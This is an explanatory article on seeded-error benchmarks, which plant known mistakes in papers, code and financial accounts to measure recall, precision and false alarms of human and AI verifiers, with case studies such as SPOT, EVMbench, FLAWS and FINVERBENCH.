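# Seeded-error benchmarks: testing verification methods with planted errors

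## What is a seeded-error benchmark, and why plant errors at all?

A seeded-error benchmark tests methods that look for mistakes. Its builders put known errors into documents, programs or datasets, give these to the method, and count how many of the errors it finds. Software engineers took up the technique in the 1970s. Researchers have since used it to test human peer reviewers and AI systems that check papers, code and reports.

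Suppose a hospital's annual report gives 1,240 admissions in a table on page 12 and repeats the number in its summary. Someone changes the number in the summary to 1,420 and writes down the place, the old value and the new one. The report is the **host**, the person who changed it is the **seeder**, and the note is the **ground-truth record**. A program or an AI model can also be the seeder. The altered number is a **planted error**, while a **natural error** is one that an author makes by accident. The seeder then passes the report to the **verifier**, the method under test, which may be a person, a program, an AI model or some combination. The verifier lists three suspected errors: the admissions number in the summary, a percentage on page 9 and a date on page 20.

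**Recall** is the share of planted errors that the verifier finds, here one out of one, or 100%. **Precision** is the share of its findings that count as correct, here one out of three, or 33%. With TP for findings that match the record (true positives), FP for findings that do not (false positives) and FN for planted errors that the verifier missed (false negatives), the formulas are:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
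- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The 33% may be too low. The hospital's staff may have gotten the percentage on page 9 wrong without anyone noticing. The record lists only planted errors, so the scoring would count that real error as a false alarm. Careful builders therefore also run the verifier on a **clean twin**, the same report without the planted error. If the verifier flags pages 9 and 20 there too, the planted error didn't cause those findings, and a person can check whether they are false alarms or natural errors. If it also flags the admissions number in the twin, where the number is right, it did not detect the alteration in the seeded copy.

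### From radar screens to program code

Gerald Weinberg gave the idea its first name, "bebugging", in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). He borrowed the idea from air defence. Operators of SAGE, the Cold War radar network of the United States, could spend eight hours at a screen waiting for something as rare as an unidentified aircraft. Tests had shown that they stayed alert only if some artificial events appeared too. Because these events were controlled, managers could also use them to measure how well each operator was doing.

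Weinberg proposed the same for programmers. A system would insert random errors into a program, log what and where they were, and hide the log from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would provide an estimate of the rate at which he was removing the unknown ones. Weinberg wanted this mainly for training, motivation and evaluation. He thought programmers would be motivated by knowing that the program contained errors and that someone else had put them there. Harlan Mills at IBM soon used the technique instead to estimate how many real faults a program still contained.

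Weinberg also conceded that nobody can imitate a program bug as faithfully as an aircraft on a radar screen, where a false target is just another dot. A planted bug has to resemble something a programmer would really have written.

### The alternative: collecting natural errors

Testers can avoid imitating errors by collecting ones that authors really made. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this for scientific papers with SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors. All the errors were serious enough for a published correction (59 errors) or a retraction (32).

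The team started from a dataset of 14,000 withdrawn papers with the reasons for withdrawal, and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment anonymously on published work. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to select comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 27,233 candidates. They then removed errors that a reader could not see without outside material, along with papers from before 2024, which left 273. Of these, they kept only cases in which the original authors had admitted the mistake. One group of annotators checked each case by hand, and a second group audited the annotations. About three in every thousand of the 27,233 candidates remained at the end.

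Besides being expensive, such a corpus contains only errors that a reader has noticed and an author has acknowledged. It therefore leaves out the errors nobody has caught, for which a new verifier would be most useful. The mix of errors also doesn't match their frequency in the literature, because Son and colleagues removed many of the duplicated figures that had dominated early versions. The final set has 37 faulty equations or proofs but only two errors of experimental setup, which are too few to say much about how well a verifier detects setup errors.

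Even the categories with more errors have too few for precise estimates. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a system called PAT on the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that contained equation or proof errors. PAT divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing effort, and merges the resulting reviews. It found 26 of the 29 errors in these papers (89.7%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT is built on, found 16 (55.2%). Standard 95% intervals for these detection rates run from about 74% to 96% for PAT and from about 38% to 72% for the single call. PAT is very probably better, but 29 errors are too few to estimate the size of its lead accurately.

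Comparing the 2026 figures with SPOT's original result also exaggerates the improvement. In 2025 the best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, reached 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. That score covered the whole corpus, including duplicated figures, and Son and colleagues required the verifier to name the right location as well as the right problem. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any finding logically equivalent to the recorded error, with a human check of each grade, and they warn that the numbers are not directly comparable. Models have clearly improved, but these results don't show by how much.

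Unlisted errors also make precision harder to measure. Son and colleagues treat their annotations as complete, so any finding that matches none of them counts as false. When experts reviewed the models' findings on a few withdrawn papers, they found one such finding that was probably right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that almost certainly should have been in square metres, a difference of a factor of 10,000. The team regards such cases as very rare, and most of the false alarms that the experts examined were indeed mistakes by the models. But the check covered few papers, and stronger verifiers will presumably find more of the errors that the annotators missed, making precision scores on natural errors less trustworthy as verifiers improve.

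### Answers already in the training data

Natural errors become known when someone explains exactly what is wrong in a published erratum, retraction notice or audit report. AI developers train their models on such text from the web, so a model may recall the answer instead of finding the error. Researchers call this problem contamination.

The clearest dispute about it concerns EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026. It tests AI agents on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The agents have to find flaws in the contracts, repair them, or exploit them in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), most of the flaws come from open audit competitions, where independent auditors look for weaknesses in a project's code. The benchmark scores detection by recall alone. OpenAI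 acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether an additional finding is a false alarm or a flaw that the human auditors missed.

Two weeks after EVMbench's release, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) argued that the best-performing models had probably been trained on the answers, because their training cutoffs fell between May and August 2025 and most of the audit reports dated from 2024 and 2025. EVMbench's builders had switched off web access during the test and added a marker string so that developers could keep the benchmark out of future training data, but neither step removes what a model has already learned. OpenZeppelin relied on the dates and did not test whether any model could reproduce a report from memory. It also acknowledged that exposure to a report would not necessarily lead a model straight to the flaw. The firm sells audits and was preparing its own AI security products,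 so it has a stake in the matter.

Its second complaint, that some of the labels are wrong, is easier to check. OpenZeppelin's researchers reviewed only audits dated after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and judged that four flaws EVMbench rated as high severity were not flaws at all. One supposed attack would drain a contract by pushing a subtraction below zero so that the result wraps round to a huge number. The contract's version of the Solidity language cancels the transaction when this happens, so the attack fails. All four cases come from contracts for Tempo, a payments blockchain. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* describes part of the benchmark as custom tasks from unreleased contracts. If these are the Tempo tasks, the labels were least reliable in the material least likely to be contaminated.

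Neither company's announcement contained a reply as of July 2026. OpenAI's had changed since launch and listed 117 flaws instead of 120, and an exploit score of 71.0% instead of 72.2%. It gives no reason for the change and does not identify the three missing flaws.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University and BlockSec, another security firm, partly tested the contamination charge. The researchers found that roughly 36 of the 40 code repositories dated from before August 2025. They then collected 22 real attacks that occurred after every model in their study had been released. If the models had earned their original scores from memory, they should have detected a smaller share of the flaws in the new cases. The best agent found 65% of them (13 out of 20, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*, 2026), compared with a best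 score of 47.5% on EVMbench's own tasks.

This does not rule out that memory inflated EVMbench scores, because the new set may have been easier. Each new case held a single flaw that a thief had already exploited, while the audit repositories often held several, some of which nobody may ever have exploited. By contrast, the exploitation success rate fell from 72.2% at EVMbench's launch to zero in 110 attempts, but Peng and colleagues had also made that task harder by giving the agents no hints and requiring them to work from the state of a live blockchain. Because both the material and the conditions changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory.

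There is firmer evidence from software repair that contamination can ruin a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real faults reported in open-source Python projects. OpenAI concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting them.

A date filter helps only for a while. Son and colleagues restricted SPOT to papers from 2024 onwards to avoid GPT-4o's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, nine months after SPOT, so its training data may include the withdrawal notices. PAT also runs web searches to catch invented papers and theorems, and a search could turn up such a notice. These possibilities don't prove a leak, but they make the 89.7% harder to interpret than a score on errors that no one had described publicly.

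### What planting buys, and what it assumes

Planting errors addresses several of these problems at once. The seeder knows each error from the start, so nobody has to wait for a reader to report it and an author to confirm it. A group that doubts a score can also plant new errors the day before a test, so no model will have been trained on them. A model that has memorized the original report might still detect a changed number just by recalling the original, so unpublished or recent reports are safer hosts.

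Planting errors also makes larger tests possible. One host can be reused for many errors, one at a time, and a program or an AI model can produce thousands of altered copies. If a verifier finds 60% of errors, a test on 29 errors estimates that rate to within about 18 percentage points either way, and a test on 1,000 to within about three. The gain is smaller when many of the errors share a few hosts, because a verifier that misreads one host may miss every error in it.

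People who collect natural errors can sometimes use the corrected version of a paper as a clean twin, but authors tend to change other things in the same revision. A seeder gets a twin that differs from the altered copy in one known place. The seeder can also control how hard an error is to find, which isn't possible with natural errors. In the hospital report, the seeder could change 1,240 to 1,241 or to 12,400, and could put the contradicting table on the next page or forty pages away. Varying one of these at a time shows where a verifier begins to fail.

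A planted error can still be a bad test item. The seeder may change a number that nothing depends on, or introduce a "mistake" that turns out to be harmless, as OpenZeppelin judged the four Tempo flaws to be. Someone therefore has to check the planted errors, though this takes less work than hunting for natural ones.

The drawback of planting errors is that it requires assuming that a verifier's performance on planted errors carries over to natural ones. This assumption can fail if planted errors of a given kind are easier or harder to spot than their natural counterparts, or if the seeder plants a different mix of errors from the one authors make. There is direct evidence on the first of these possibilities. Choosing between two verifiers only requires their ranking to carry over, but using 80% recall on planted errors to predict recall on next month's reports requires the number itself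 to carry over.

Even using a benchmark only to rank methods assumes that their order will hold on other errors, and collections of natural errors depend on this assumption too. In the study by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools ranked second among 26 configurations on EVMbench's audit flaws but last among the eight tested on the recent attacks. Both sets consisted of natural errors in smart contracts.

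## How is a corpus of planted errors built?

Builders choose the hosts, decide what kinds of error to plant and where, make the changes, and check that each one is a real error that a reader could find. They then remove signs of the editing, record what they changed, and keep an unaltered copy for comparison. A mistake at any of these steps can distort the score of every verifier tested on the corpus.

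### Choosing the hosts

Good host papers contain few natural errors and are too recent for the tested models to have seen them in training. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the most scrutinized papers tend to be older.

For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) prioritized recent papers. They took 30 from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Half were astrophysics papers from 22 April 2026 and half were machine-learning papers from 15 July 2026, both after the training cutoff of every model they used.

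Practical limits narrow the choice further. Seeding programs usually edit a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to produce the PDF. Of the 60 astrophysics papers posted on the chosen day, only 24 were within the team's 20-page limit, and the seeding software could not process seven of those. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise discarded papers whose source did not compile, or which lacked the equations, theorems and argument paragraphs where their software looks for places to plant errors. This left 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Such corpora therefore probably contain few long papers or papers with unusual files.

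### Deciding what to plant, and how much

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors from a fixed list that covers citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, each at three levels of severity, with 33 sub-types in all. One "subtle" number error changes the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A "clear" one changes 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in one place, and a "blatant" one gives two shares of a whole that add up to 115%.

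With such a list, builders can report recall for each type and severity. The severity labels are only the builders' judgment, though. For example, one edit labelled subtle moves the start of a sum from n = 1 to n = 0, which makes the first term divide by zero because every term has n² in its denominator.

Builders also need a way to choose where to plant each error. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that marks the passages that could hold an error and the kind each could hold, such as a wrong sign in an equation, circular reasoning in a proof, or reversed cause and effect in a paragraph about an experiment. An AI model then chose among the marked passages. In the runs where it had a choice, it altered 44% of the longest equations but only 22% of the shortest, and it altered later equations more often. A builder who wants an even spread can use a random-number generator to choose instead.

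The number of errors per host varies widely. Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy had four errors, one of each type, and across the three copies each type appeared once at each severity. Nguyen and colleagues planted between 29 and 60 errors per paper, 3,365 in total. Dense planting reduces the number of readings needed to test a given number of errors. But few real papers contain forty mistakes, and the edits may interfere with one another. Dense planting also lowers the recall of tools that report only their most serious findings. Two of the systems Nguyen and colleagues tested give five to ten comments per paper, so they had little chance of high recall.

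### Planting by hand, by rule and by AI model

Planting by hand suits errors that require knowledge of the subject. Suppose the hospital with 1,240 admissions also reports 6,200 days of care, which gives an average stay of 5.0 days. Some patients came more than once, so only 1,000 people were admitted. A statistician could plant an error by dividing by people instead of admissions, which changes the average stay to 6.2 days. The division is correct but uses the wrong denominator, a mistake a real analyst might make. Planting errors this way is slow. When Liu and Shah tested AI models as reviewers in 2023, they used 13 short papers and put one error in each by hand.

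A program can plant errors much faster by applying fixed rules, which software testers call mutation operators. One operator replaces "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". In an online shop's code, this could turn a discount on orders of £100 or more into one on orders above £100, so a customer who spends exactly £100 pays full price. In a company's accounts, a rule might raise one expense by 10% and leave the printed total unchanged.

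Rules take little effort to apply and are repeatable, and the program can log every change exactly. But they don't depend on what the text means, so they produce many errors that no person would make. Some tools are designed to correct for this. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) explains that SemSeed reuses edit patterns from real bug fixes, while BUGFARM chooses locations where errors should be hard for a detector to find.

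An AI model can plant errors with some of the speed of rules while taking meaning into account. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had a model trace a paper's argument from its results to its conclusions and main finding, and then break one of the links. One paper reported that ChatGPT had a consistency score of 0.907. The model changed the score to 0.807 in a table and rewrote the description of the result to call it slightly lower, so that it no longer supported the paper's conclusion.

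The instructions given to the model matter a great deal. Dycke and Gurevych required each edit to damage the paper's soundness, change nothing else and read naturally. To vary the edits, they had the model target findings, conclusions and results separately. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their models less freedom. For each edit, the model received the paper, a description of one error sub-type and a rule about which passages qualified, and had to return a single change.

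### Checking each planted error

A planted error is a fair test item only if it is wrong, it matters, and the verifier has enough information to notice it. Software can catch formal faults in an edit. Zubeldia and colleagues used a program that accepted an edit only if the original text occurred exactly once, the new text differed from it, the citation keys stayed the same, and the paper still compiled. An edit can meet all these conditions without being an error.

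The simplest way a planted error can fail is by having no effect. Suppose a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and continues while the counter is less than 10. If a seeder changes "is less than 10" to "is not equal to 10", the program behaves exactly as before. Software testers call this an equivalent mutant. A mathematical example is renaming the index of a sum.

Builders disagree about how much an error has to matter. Zubeldia and colleagues included "affect" for "effect" among their subtle general issues. Nguyen and colleagues rejected anything that resembled a typo. They had an AI model answer four questions about each edit:

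- Is the altered passage well formed?
- Is there something definite to check it against?
- Does the edit contradict that evidence?
- Is the change merely cosmetic?

An edit survived only if the answers were yes, yes, yes and no.

The evidence question guards against errors that nobody could find. If a seeder changes the hospital's admissions to 1,420 in both the table and the summary, the two agree again and a reader has no evidence of the error. An example from Zubeldia and colleagues comes close to this. Their seeder changed the number of galaxies in one row of a table from 47,279 to 47,269. According to the accompanying note, the abstract still gives a total of about 290,000, but a difference of ten is too small to show in that rounded figure. Nothing in the paper reveals the change unless the table includes other figures that depend on the original number.

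Whether an error is visible can also depend on the verifier's tools. Another of their errors replaces 14.3%, a figure quoted from an earlier paper, with 16.5%. A verifier that can't open that paper would have to know the figure already to catch the error.

Seeding can also create a second error by accident. In one case described by Nguyen and colleagues, the program marked only the multiplication sign in "5 × 10⁻⁶" for replacement, so the edit produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". The intended error was a wrong magnitude, but a verifier could flag the garbled notation without noticing the wrong magnitude.

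Automatic checks miss some of these faults, so builders usually have people inspect a sample. One member of Nguyen's team examined 40 errors that had passed every filter and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous, and two not to be errors. With a sample this small, the share of valid errors in the whole corpus could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%.

Builders can check errors planted in code by running the program. Eslamloo and Roy had a model write 4,275 pairs of Java methods based on real bugs. Each pair contains a method with a defect that can crash the program, and a repaired version of it. They tested 500 pairs and confirmed that the repair removed the intended defect in 84.2% of them. Some of the other pairs may still be valid, because a test can fail to trigger a defect that exists.

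Planted errors that are not errors lower the highest score a verifier can fairly reach. If one in ten entries in the ground-truth record is invalid, a perfect verifier will score about 90%.

### Removing traces of the edit

An edit may contradict the surrounding text. Verifiers are often supposed to find such mismatches, but a sentence that contradicts the next one is easier to catch than most real mistakes. Dycke and Gurevych therefore had the model update the text, tables and captions to match each change, leaving only the intended gap in the argument. They did not alter the figures. This was harmless in their study because they tested only systems that read text, but a verifier that also reads images might detect a chart that disagrees with its caption.

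A change of style can also reveal an edit. One error in the astrophysics set adds a long clause to a paper about objects orbiting within a disk of gas. The clause extends the paper's result to "all classes of compact binary inspirals", whatever their masses or the source of turbulence. A verifier might flag the clause because it sounds unlike the rest of the paper, without identifying why the claim is unsupported.

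Eslamloo and Roy showed how much a superficial cue, length, can help a model identify buggy code. They gave models the buggy and repaired versions of real Java methods and asked which was which. Repairs usually add code, such as a check for a missing value. A rule that labeled the shorter version as buggy was right 84.7% of the time, while two models trained for the task reached 70.4% and 74.8%. On the 36 pairs where the repair added no length, both models did about as well as chance.

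Builders of seeded corpora can run a similar check, although those errors were natural and a verifier that sees only one version can't compare lengths. They can test whether a crude rule based on length, position or writing style picks out the altered passages. If it does, a verifier could score well without understanding the subject.

Dycke and Gurevych used harmless edits as a further control. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spellings to British ones, introduced small language mistakes and moved tables. If a verifier responds as strongly to these changes as to planted errors, it is probably reacting to the editing.

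### Keeping a record and a clean twin

For each error, the ground-truth record should give the location, the old and new text, the error type, and the reason the new text is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also collected related passages from elsewhere in the paper and checked each edit against them. A replacement that is longer or shorter than the original shifts everything after it. Their program therefore made the edits from the end of the paper backwards, which kept the recorded positions of the remaining edits correct.

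Zubeldia and colleagues kept a clean copy of every paper and ran each verifier on it to check for false alarms. Of eleven earlier AI reviewers and benchmarks they compared, only the one by Dycke and Gurevych had a full control for them. Nguyen and colleagues had no such control, so they report recall but not precision. The clean copy should also go through the same software as the altered ones, so that formatting differences don't reveal which papers contain planted errors.

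### FLAWS from start to finish

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models for nearly all of this work. They wanted errors serious enough to invalidate a paper's main claims. They chose as hosts 623 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and first posted on arXiv after January that year. Peer reviewers had therefore read every host, and most of the tested models had training cutoffs before the papers appeared.

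Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each read all the papers and listed each paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, the model rewrote one or more passages to undermine it, without using a fixed list of error types. The team prompted the models for mistakes that a paper's authors might really have made, and that take expert knowledge to spot but can be identified from the text alone. To avoid giveaways, the team ruled out typos, formatting mistakes and sentences that directly contradict adjacent ones. The models also had to keep each paper coherent, editing several sections if necessary.

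One of the hosts is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and software assigns papers by a score. In the formulas below, T measures how closely a paper matches the reviewer's own work, and b is 1 if the reviewer bid for it and 0 otherwise:

- original: score = ½ × T × 2ᵇ
- altered by Gemini: score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

According to Gemini's explanation, the average T in one of the paper's datasets is 0.52. At that value, a bid raises the original score from 0.26 to 0.52, but raises the altered score only to 0.36. The alteration makes bidding much less influential, which undermines the claim that colluders can obtain up to 30% of each other's papers.

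This example also shows why it can be hard to decide whether a planted error is valid. A conference could use the altered formula. It is an error only in relation to the rest of the paper, where the reported success looks too high for such a small bonus. Gemini inferred this from typical scores, without re-running the experiment.

The two models wrote 13,179 candidates between them. The table shows how many each filter removed, calculated from Xi and colleagues' totals.

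| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: removed | Left | GPT-5: removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates before filtering | – | 4,025 | – | 9,154 |
| Not a valid new error | 17 | 4,008 | 49 | 9,105 |
| Too easy, in the model's judgment | 635 | 3,373 | 7,383 | 1,722 |
| No close match for the original passage | 402 | 2,971 | 364 | 1,358 |
| Model found its own error | 1,411 | 1,560 | 726 | 632 |
| PDF did not compile | 273 | 1,287 | 164 | 468 |
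| Random choice of one error per paper | 839 | 448 | 203 | 265 |

For the validity filter, a fresh copy of the planting model checked that the new text did not reveal its own error or merely point out a weakness the paper already had. It then estimated how often a model reviewing the paper would find the error, and rejected the error if the estimate was above about 20%.

Models sometimes misquote the passage they are replacing, so the next filter used a program to search the source for the quoted text. If there was no exact match, the program accepted a passage that scored above 0.9 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduced the risk of putting an edit in the wrong place.

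The model then listed every passage that the edit had made wrong. For the collusion paper, it added to the ground-truth record five passages that reported the colluders' success. Finally, another fresh copy of the model, told that someone had tried to break a claim, read the altered source and looked for the error. If it found the right passage, the team discarded the candidate. The team found that the filters had removed mostly trivial mathematics, direct contradictions, methods that obviously could not work, and violations of well-known principles.

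The surviving 448 and 265 errors make up the 713 paper-error pairs. There were only 623 hosts, so at least 90 papers must appear twice, with a different error in each copy. The filters also changed the mix of errors. GPT-5 wrote 2,186 valid errors about how a method was implemented, but only 16 of these reached the benchmark. Of the 713 errors, 361 concern a paper's assumptions and just 19 concern its reported results. FLAWS is therefore a weak test of how well a verifier would catch an error like the hospital's altered admissions figure.

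Human annotators examined 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid. The other eight mostly restated an assumption or pointed to an existing limitation. The annotators found no edits that clashed with the surrounding text.

Xi and colleagues describe a trade-off between scale and validity. Automatic seeding can produce hundreds of errors but can't guarantee that each one meets every criterion, while checking each error by hand gives better validity but a much smaller set. As an example of an invalid error, Xi and colleagues cite one out of 58 in a subset that two annotators had each checked. The larger count suggests a higher rate, with roughly 55 of the 713 errors invalid. The filter that discards errors the model can find may raise this rate, because the model is less likely to flag a planted change that isn't actually an error, so more of those changes stay in the set.

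Of the five leading late-2025 models tested, GPT-5 did best, locating the planted error in 39.1% of cases with ten guesses and 9.0% with one. The team also applied the procedure to 100 computer-science papers outside machine learning, which yielded 115 errors. GPT-5 located 46.3% of these with ten guesses. The scores are low partly because the filters removed errors that the planting models found or predicted other models would find. GPT-5 would presumably have located a larger share of the 13,179 candidates that the two planting models wrote before filtering.

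## How are a verifier's findings scored against the planted errors?

The ground-truth record for the hospital report has one entry: the summary gives 1,420 admissions where the original gave 1,240. But verifiers describe errors in their own words. One might write that the summary and the table on page 12 give different admissions figures, which plainly counts as finding the error. Another might say that the table is wrong, which catches the contradiction but identifies the wrong number as the error. A third might say only that someone should check the summary's figures, which names the right place but no error.

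The **matcher** is the rule or model that decides which of these findings count. Every recall and precision figure depends on it. A lenient matcher raises both, and one that happens to suit a particular verifier's writing style can change how the verifiers rank.

### Rules on location and wording

The simplest matchers compare line numbers and words. Song (2026) used one in *When Does a Second Model Help?* to compare ways of having AI models review AI-written work. The corpus has 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Each artifact has one factual error, one internal contradiction and one error from each of three other types, such as missing functionality.

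The AI reviewers had to return a list of findings, each with a location, a description and an error type. The matcher compares a finding with each of the five planted errors in that artifact and adds up points:

- **Location:** 3 points if the finding names the same line as the record, or 1 point if it names a line within five of it.
- **Wording:** up to 4 points, in proportion to the share of the record's keywords that appear in the finding.
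- **Type:** 1 point if the finding gives the same error type.

The matcher assigns a finding to the planted error with the highest score, if that score is at least 2. Each planted error can count only once per review.

Suppose line 40 of a Korean tutorial tells readers to make a backup after deleting their old data, although an earlier section tells them to do it first. The record calls this an internal contradiction and has ten Korean keywords. Four possible findings would score as follows:

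| Finding | Location | Wording | Type | Total | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 40: this sentence is too long", with the wrong type and no shared keywords | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| "Line 43: the file name is inconsistent", with the right type and no shared keywords | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis in Korean, with the right type, five shared keywords and no line number | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
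| Correct diagnosis in English, with the right type, no shared keywords and no line number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The matcher accepts two findings unrelated to the backup and rejects one that explains the problem correctly. Without a line number, a finding must match a quarter of the record's keywords to pass, or half if its type is wrong. An English finding can share only numbers, names and code fragments with a Korean record. Song's instructions also allowed reviewers to give a paragraph or section instead of a line, so a reviewer could follow them and still lose the three points for location.

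Small differences in the rule matter too. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier paper on the same corpus, sets the threshold at more than 2 instead of at least 2, so the irrelevant finding on line 43 would fail.

These mistakes may not affect every method equally. In one method, the model that had written an artifact reviewed it in a fresh session. In the first run, 20 of that method's 30 reviews were in English, while the other methods' reviews were mostly in Korean. Song acknowledges that the matcher may have given the English reviews too little credit, but did not check the matcher's decisions by hand, so nobody knows how much language affected the comparison. A builder could find out by having people check a random sample of matched and unmatched findings from each verifier.

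### A fixed number of guesses

A verifier can usually raise its recall by reporting more suspected errors. To remove this advantage, Xi and colleagues had every verifier in FLAWS submit the same number of passages, ranked by how likely each was to contain the error. At GPT-5's scores, a person checking 100 papers would find 39 planted errors by reading ten passages per paper, or nine by reading one per paper.

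Requiring ten guesses per paper makes recall comparable across verifiers but gives little information about precision. Each paper contains one planted error, so most of the guesses must be wrong. A verifier also has to name ten passages in a flawless paper, so we can't tell whether it would otherwise have reported none. A matcher still has to decide whether a guessed passage is the altered one.

### An AI model as judge

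An AI model can recognize the same error described in different words or languages. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to match findings to natural errors in mathematics. Their ArxivMathGradingBench contains 100 papers with 109 errors. The team searched for papers with a revision whose comment mentioned fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, then checked each case by hand. The verifier lists the locations of suspected errors in each paper, and GPT-5.4 mini decides whether each location matches a recorded error.

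The record gives only the error's location, such as "Lemma 4.1". A verifier that objects to the right lemma for the wrong reason therefore gets full credit, just as one that objects to the right line does under Song's rule. A better judge can't fix this, because the record doesn't describe the error.

For a second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues therefore used errors with written explanations. They compiled 24 errors from mathematicians' referee reports on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Each entry quotes the faulty passage and explains what is wrong with it. The verifier has to do the same, and GPT-5.5 judges whether its findings match the entries. The team's own method, which splits a proof into self-contained parts and checks each one, found 66% of the errors with 77% precision. A model that read the whole proof at once found 54% with 76% precision.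 With only 24 errors, the difference in recall is about three errors.

### Correct findings that count as false alarms

All of these matchers count a correct report of a natural error as a false alarm if the error is missing from the record. In Song's study, fresh-session reviews produced an average of 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error, so precision was about 31%. If one of the other 3.1 findings per artifact were a natural error, precision would be about 53%. Song did not have anyone look for natural errors, but notes that some of the unmatched findings may be real defects.

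Collections of natural errors have the same problem, so Barkallah and colleagues treat the count of false alarms on ArxivMathGradingBench as an upper bound and the measured precision as a lower bound. On FirstProofGradingBench they treat the referees' list of errors as complete, which lets them calculate precision directly, but two or three referees can overlook an error in a difficult proof.

A clean twin shows which findings the planted error didn't cause, but an expert still has to judge whether they are correct. The expert should review unmatched findings from every verifier in the comparison, without knowing which verifier made each one. Otherwise, correct extra findings may count as false alarms for some verifiers but not for others.

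### Verifiers that flag almost everything

In some benchmarks, the verifier reports only whether a document contains an error, so its findings don't need to be matched to the planted errors. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of clean documents that the verifier flags.

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the annual accounts of 43 large US companies. A program changed one figure at a time, usually by between 0.5% and 20%, to produce 1,942 altered sets of accounts. In 119 of them, the changed figure was on a line left out of the formatted accounts, so the verifier never saw it. Scoring these cases would penalise a careful verifier for passing the accounts and reward one that flagged everything. Panda relabelled them as "not enough information" and excluded them from the scores.

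Panda then tested AI models on the 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones, and obtained 14 complete runs, each with a different model. Nine of the 14 models flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean sets. Seven of these, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, clean or altered, so their recall and false-alarm rate were both 100%.

The F1 score, a common summary measure, hides this failure. It combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A verifier that flags all 105 sets has 100% recall and 59% precision, for an F1 of 74.3%. Panda also wrote a conventional program that checks 15 accounting relationships. It found 51.6% of the errors with no false alarms, but its F1 was only 68.1%. The program scores lower even though an auditor could use its warnings to identify sets with errors, which is impossible when every set is flagged.

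Adding rules did not solve the problem. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it flagged every altered set of accounts but also every clean one. Some of the added rules hold only when the accounts show every item that makes up a total, and the simplified accounts often didn't.

In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 did the arithmetic correctly but treated missing lines as errors. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the $35.0 billion total for current assets as an error. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified accounts did not list.

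The instructions probably encouraged false alarms. Panda gave the models a checklist of relationships to examine, including simplified subtotals. Panda also has a version of the instructions that tells the models not to assume the visible items are complete, but has not compared the models using it. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to only one set of instructions, and these models might flag clean accounts less often with better ones.

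Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did far better under the same instructions, flagging all 62 altered sets and none of the clean ones. However, the alterations had introduced telltale decimals. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the accounts, Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66.1%. The decimals had therefore changed the gaps between models as well as their individual scores.

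### Missed bugs and rejected correct code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) also uses clean twins, for the code that engineers use to design computer chips. It has 114 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, but one meets it and the other has a bug. Most of the bugs are natural errors made by AI code generators. The reviewer sees one module at a time and decides whether it is correct.

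Mahmud reports the share of buggy modules that each of 12 AI models accepts and the share of correct modules that it rejects. Together, the models accepted 59 of 1,368 buggy modules (4.3%) and rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones (23.8%). Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so recall hardly distinguishes them. Their rates of rejecting correct code ranged from 2% to 59%.

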